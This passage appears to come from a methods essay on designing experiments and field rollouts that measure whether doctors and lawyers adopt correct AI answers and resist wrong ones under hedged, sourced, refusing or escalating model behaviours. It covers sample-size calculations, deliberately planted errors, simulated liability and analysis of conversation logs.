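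### Measuring a refusal or a referral

The two rates need adjusting for refusals, which contain no answer to adopt or resist. Researchers can use the answer the model would have given, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their unseen assistant. They can then sort every case by whether the professional was right at first and whether the hidden answer was right, and count the correct final decisions in each group.

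When the model refuses to answer, the professional will probably keep nearly all of her right answers and correct few of her wrong ones. This gives a baseline without the model's help that the other behaviours have to improve on. A study that reported only resistance to the model's wrong answers would make refusal look best, because a refusal gives her no wrong answer to follow.

When the model escalates by suggesting a call to a haematologist, the participant needs to be able to reach one. Otherwise, the study only tests another kind of refusal. The researchers could put a haematologist on call, or ask several to answer the cases in advance and release one of their replies after a delay. They should leave any mistakes in those replies, because specialists make mistakes in practice too. They should include the wait in the participant's time and count the haematologist's time separately.

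The researchers should also count severe errors. As in NOHARM, specialists could list each case's required and dangerous actions. For the generalist's patient, ordering the full dose might be a severe error of commission, and failing to arrange any monitoring one of omission. For the litigator, the equivalent omission would be failing to address the trial decision against her in her brief. Her cases could again come from disputes that courts have since decided.

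What she checked may explain why one behaviour did better. The software can record whether she opened the drug's labelling, which passage she read and for how long, and whether she contacted anyone. Suppose hedged and sourced answers both raise resistance to 60%, but participants check the labelling for 70% of the hedged answers and only 30% of the sourced ones. The sourced answers may then be persuading people who haven't looked at the sources, which is worrying if the sources are misleading.

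Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether apparent support from sources causes people to accept wrong answers. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, merely cover the same subject, or contradict it, and would give some participants no sources.

### How many professionals it would need

In the CORA study, physicians kept a right answer only 35% of the time when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. Suppose the researchers want to know whether hedged answers raise that to 60%. They choose 80% power, which means that if the true difference is this large, four out of five studies of this size would detect it. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

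n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.35 and p₂ is 0.60. That gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0625, or about 59 decisions.

Only decisions where the professional was right and the model was wrong count towards resistance. In the CORA study, that was 48 of 736 decisions, or 6.5%. At that rate, each group would have to make about 900 decisions to produce 59 that count.

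The true number is somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to be similar. If a doctor usually defers to the model, her fourth decision adds less information than a new participant's first. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the 59 by 1 + ρk, where ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1, and k is the average number of other relevant decisions from the same person. Goh and colleagues assumed a ρ of between 0.05 and 0.15 for doctors' scores when they planned their trial.

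The table uses 0.10 and assumes 16 cases per person. In the last two rows, the researchers choose how often the model is wrong, and participants working alone get half of those cases right.

| How often the model is wrong | Relevant decisions per person | Relevant decisions needed per group | Professionals needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the CORA study | 1 | 65 | 62 |
| 4 cases of 16 | 2 | 68 | 34 |
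| 8 cases of 16 | 4 | 80 | 20 |

A study of all four behaviours needs about 250 professionals and roughly 4,000 decisions in the first row, but 80 professionals in the last. This difference is the main reason researchers add errors on purpose.

Even 80 professionals may be too few. Four behaviours make six pairs, so testing every pair gives six chances of a false positive. A standard correction for this raises the last row from 20 to about 31 professionals per group. People may also differ more in how readily they defer than in their test scores. If ρ were 0.3, each group would need about 30 professionals even without the correction. A rise of 25 percentage points is also large. Detecting a smaller one, from 35% to 45%, takes 373 relevant decisions per group, or about 126 professionals after allowing for repeated answers.

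A study that is too small can produce estimates too imprecise to be of much practical use. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* estimates that the odds of physicians keeping or worsening their answers were 46 times as high after a biased response from the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. This gives good reason to think that biased responses were harmful, but the interval is too wide to show how harmful.

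### What happens when researchers add errors

Even a small trial can detect harm if researchers plant errors in the AI's advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training on AI, worked through six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Half could get suggestions without errors, and the other half could get suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

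Participants who notice many errors will trust the model less, and may resist more of its wrong answers than a doctor would on the ward. Starting with a run of correct answers, as in the mammography experiment, can offset this, though it may make them trust the model more than they would a real one. The researchers could also withhold feedback, as Chanda and colleagues did, so that participants don't learn the error rate as they go. Putting errors in four of the 16 cases instead of eight arouses less suspicion but requires 14 more professionals per group.

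Errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Researchers should instead run the model on thousands of cases and oversample those it got wrong. This is slower, but it preserves the plausible wording and relevant-looking sources that make real mistakes hard to catch. Researchers should tell participants afterwards which answers were wrong, so that nobody treats a patient with a wrong dose from the study.

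Adding errors also distorts the overall result. Suppose hedging raises resistance from 35% to 60% but lowers adoption from 75% to 65%. The table shows how many final decisions would be right out of 100 disagreements in which either the professional or the model was right, but not both.

| Model right in | Without hedges | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 disagreements, as in the study | 55 | 62.5 |
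| 80 of 100 disagreements, as on the ward | 67 | 64 |

The hedge helps in the study but does slight harm on the ward, even though people respond to it in exactly the same way in both. Researchers should therefore report adoption and resistance separately, then recalculate the total for the mix of right and wrong answers a real user would see. They should also weight errors by severity, since three extra mistakes might be worth accepting if the hedge prevents one fatal dose.

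Independent specialists should rate the difficulty of each case before the study starts. Cusacovich and colleagues instead defined difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors had done. They found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest, but their definition partly builds in this pattern. If the unassisted doctors happened to get every attempt at a case right, the assisted group could only equal them or do worse.

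### Imitating liability

The participants in these trials risked very little. Goh and colleagues paid trainees $100 and senior doctors up to $200, and Everett and colleagues paid almost the same, whatever the quality of their answers. Cusacovich and colleagues paid nothing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. An accountable expert might check more carefully than the participants in these trials did, or defer to the model to protect herself.

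The simplest remedy is to reduce participants' pay when they make errors. A participant might start with $300 and lose $10 for each mild error and $100 for each severe one. The scheme has to penalise omissions too, or participants could protect their money by recommending nothing. The penalty is still small and certain, whereas a lawsuit is unlikely, arrives years later and can threaten a career. The payment also doesn't reproduce a doctor's concern for a patient she has met.

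The researchers could instead require a written justification and tell each participant, before the first case, that a senior specialist will read her reasons and question her about them. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that this works best if she doesn't know the specialist's views, so the researchers shouldn't reveal whether the specialist likes AI. Because writing may itself improve her thinking, a second group should write the same notes without expecting anyone to review them, so that the comparison isolates the effect of accountability. This method imitates professional scrutiny fairly well, but the specialist can't take away her licence, and she may not have ten minutes to write on a real ward.

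Mock jurors could then read the record and decide whether the participant had been negligent. If she gave a wrong dose after a hedged answer and the patient in the story bled, they would see the model's reply, what she checked and what she wrote. The researchers could compare the jurors' judgments across the four behaviours. They might find that a hedge helps her avoid errors but makes her look more negligent when she misses one, which would show a hospital that her interests and the patient's conflict.

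The jurors would see only cases that ended badly, so their verdicts would measure a professional's exposure to liability rather than the quality of her decision. The researchers also need to tell participants about the jurors in advance if they want to see whether the prospect of being judged changes how participants behave.

Half of the participants assigned to each behaviour could work under one of these forms of accountability and half without it. This would mainly show whether accountability changes how the behaviours rank. If sourced answers do best in both halves, a hospital can be more confident that they would also do best under real liability. This comparison needs several times as many participants as the basic study, so it makes sense to run it only on the two behaviours that did best there.

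### What conversation logs can show

Experiments are short and artificial, so researchers also need to observe ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message from public collections of conversations. A language model classified each message as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. When there was something to check, users checked or challenged the answer about 29% of the time.

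About 32% of those answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Users checked answers slightly more often, relative to challenging them, when the answers expressed uncertainty. When users were looking for information, challenges tended to be more common if the model refused. Both patterns are what one might expect, but the models chose when to hedge and when to refuse, so they may have hedged on questions whose answers users would have checked anyway.

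The logs also don't show whether an answer was right, whether the user opened a link, or whether she checked the answer elsewhere. If the litigator read a cited case in another window and then asked her next question, the analysis would record her as accepting the answer without a visible check. Most of the users were probably not experts asking about their own field. A hospital could learn more from its own records by matching each conversation to the prescription, the pages the doctor opened and any call to a specialist, with suitable protection for patients and staff.

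### Introducing a behaviour in stages

A hospital can get stronger evidence by introducing a new behaviour gradually. Suppose it has eight wards and wants to replace plain answers with hedged ones. Two wards, chosen at random, switch each month until all eight have switched. In the second month, four wards use hedged answers and four don't, a comparison the colonoscopy study lacked. If errors fall everywhere because the hospital has hired another pharmacist, it will see them fall in the wards that haven't switched too.

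Severe errors are too rare to be the only outcome. If 2% of the relevant prescriptions contain one, showing that a new behaviour halves the rate takes about 2,300 prescriptions in each group, and more once the researchers allow for similarities between prescriptions from the same ward. Yet questions like the generalist's might come up only a few times a month. The hospital could also track more frequent events, such as whether doctors consult the labelling or ring a specialist. Reviewers who don't know which version each ward used could grade a sample of decisions. Doctors who move between wards will take their habits with them, which will make any difference between the versions harder to detect.

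*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) shows why a field study should last for months. It followed clinicians in Kenya with and without AI Consult, a tool that reviews their notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Over time, the clinicians who saw the alerts triggered fewer of them. The researchers concluded that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians might also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, so independent grading matters. Physicians who rated a sample of visits tended to give worse grades where the alerts were more severe.

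Doctors could also start to rely on the AI too heavily. They might stop checking hedged answers, lose skill or skip calls to the haematologist, and a one-hour trial can't detect these changes.

A hospital could test a clinician every three months with ten simulated cases, five with the model and five without. A falling score on the cases without the model would suggest that her own skill is fading. If she keeps that skill but accepts more of the model's wrong answers, she has probably become less watchful. The hospital should use new cases of similar difficulty each time and include a few errors of the kind the current model makes.

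The model will probably be updated during the same months, and an update that makes its answers more accurate, or just more fluent, could immediately change how much doctors rely on them. The hospital should therefore record which version produced each reply and, if it is safe, keep a few randomly chosen wards on the old version for a month after each update. It could then see how much of any change came from the doctors and how much from the model.
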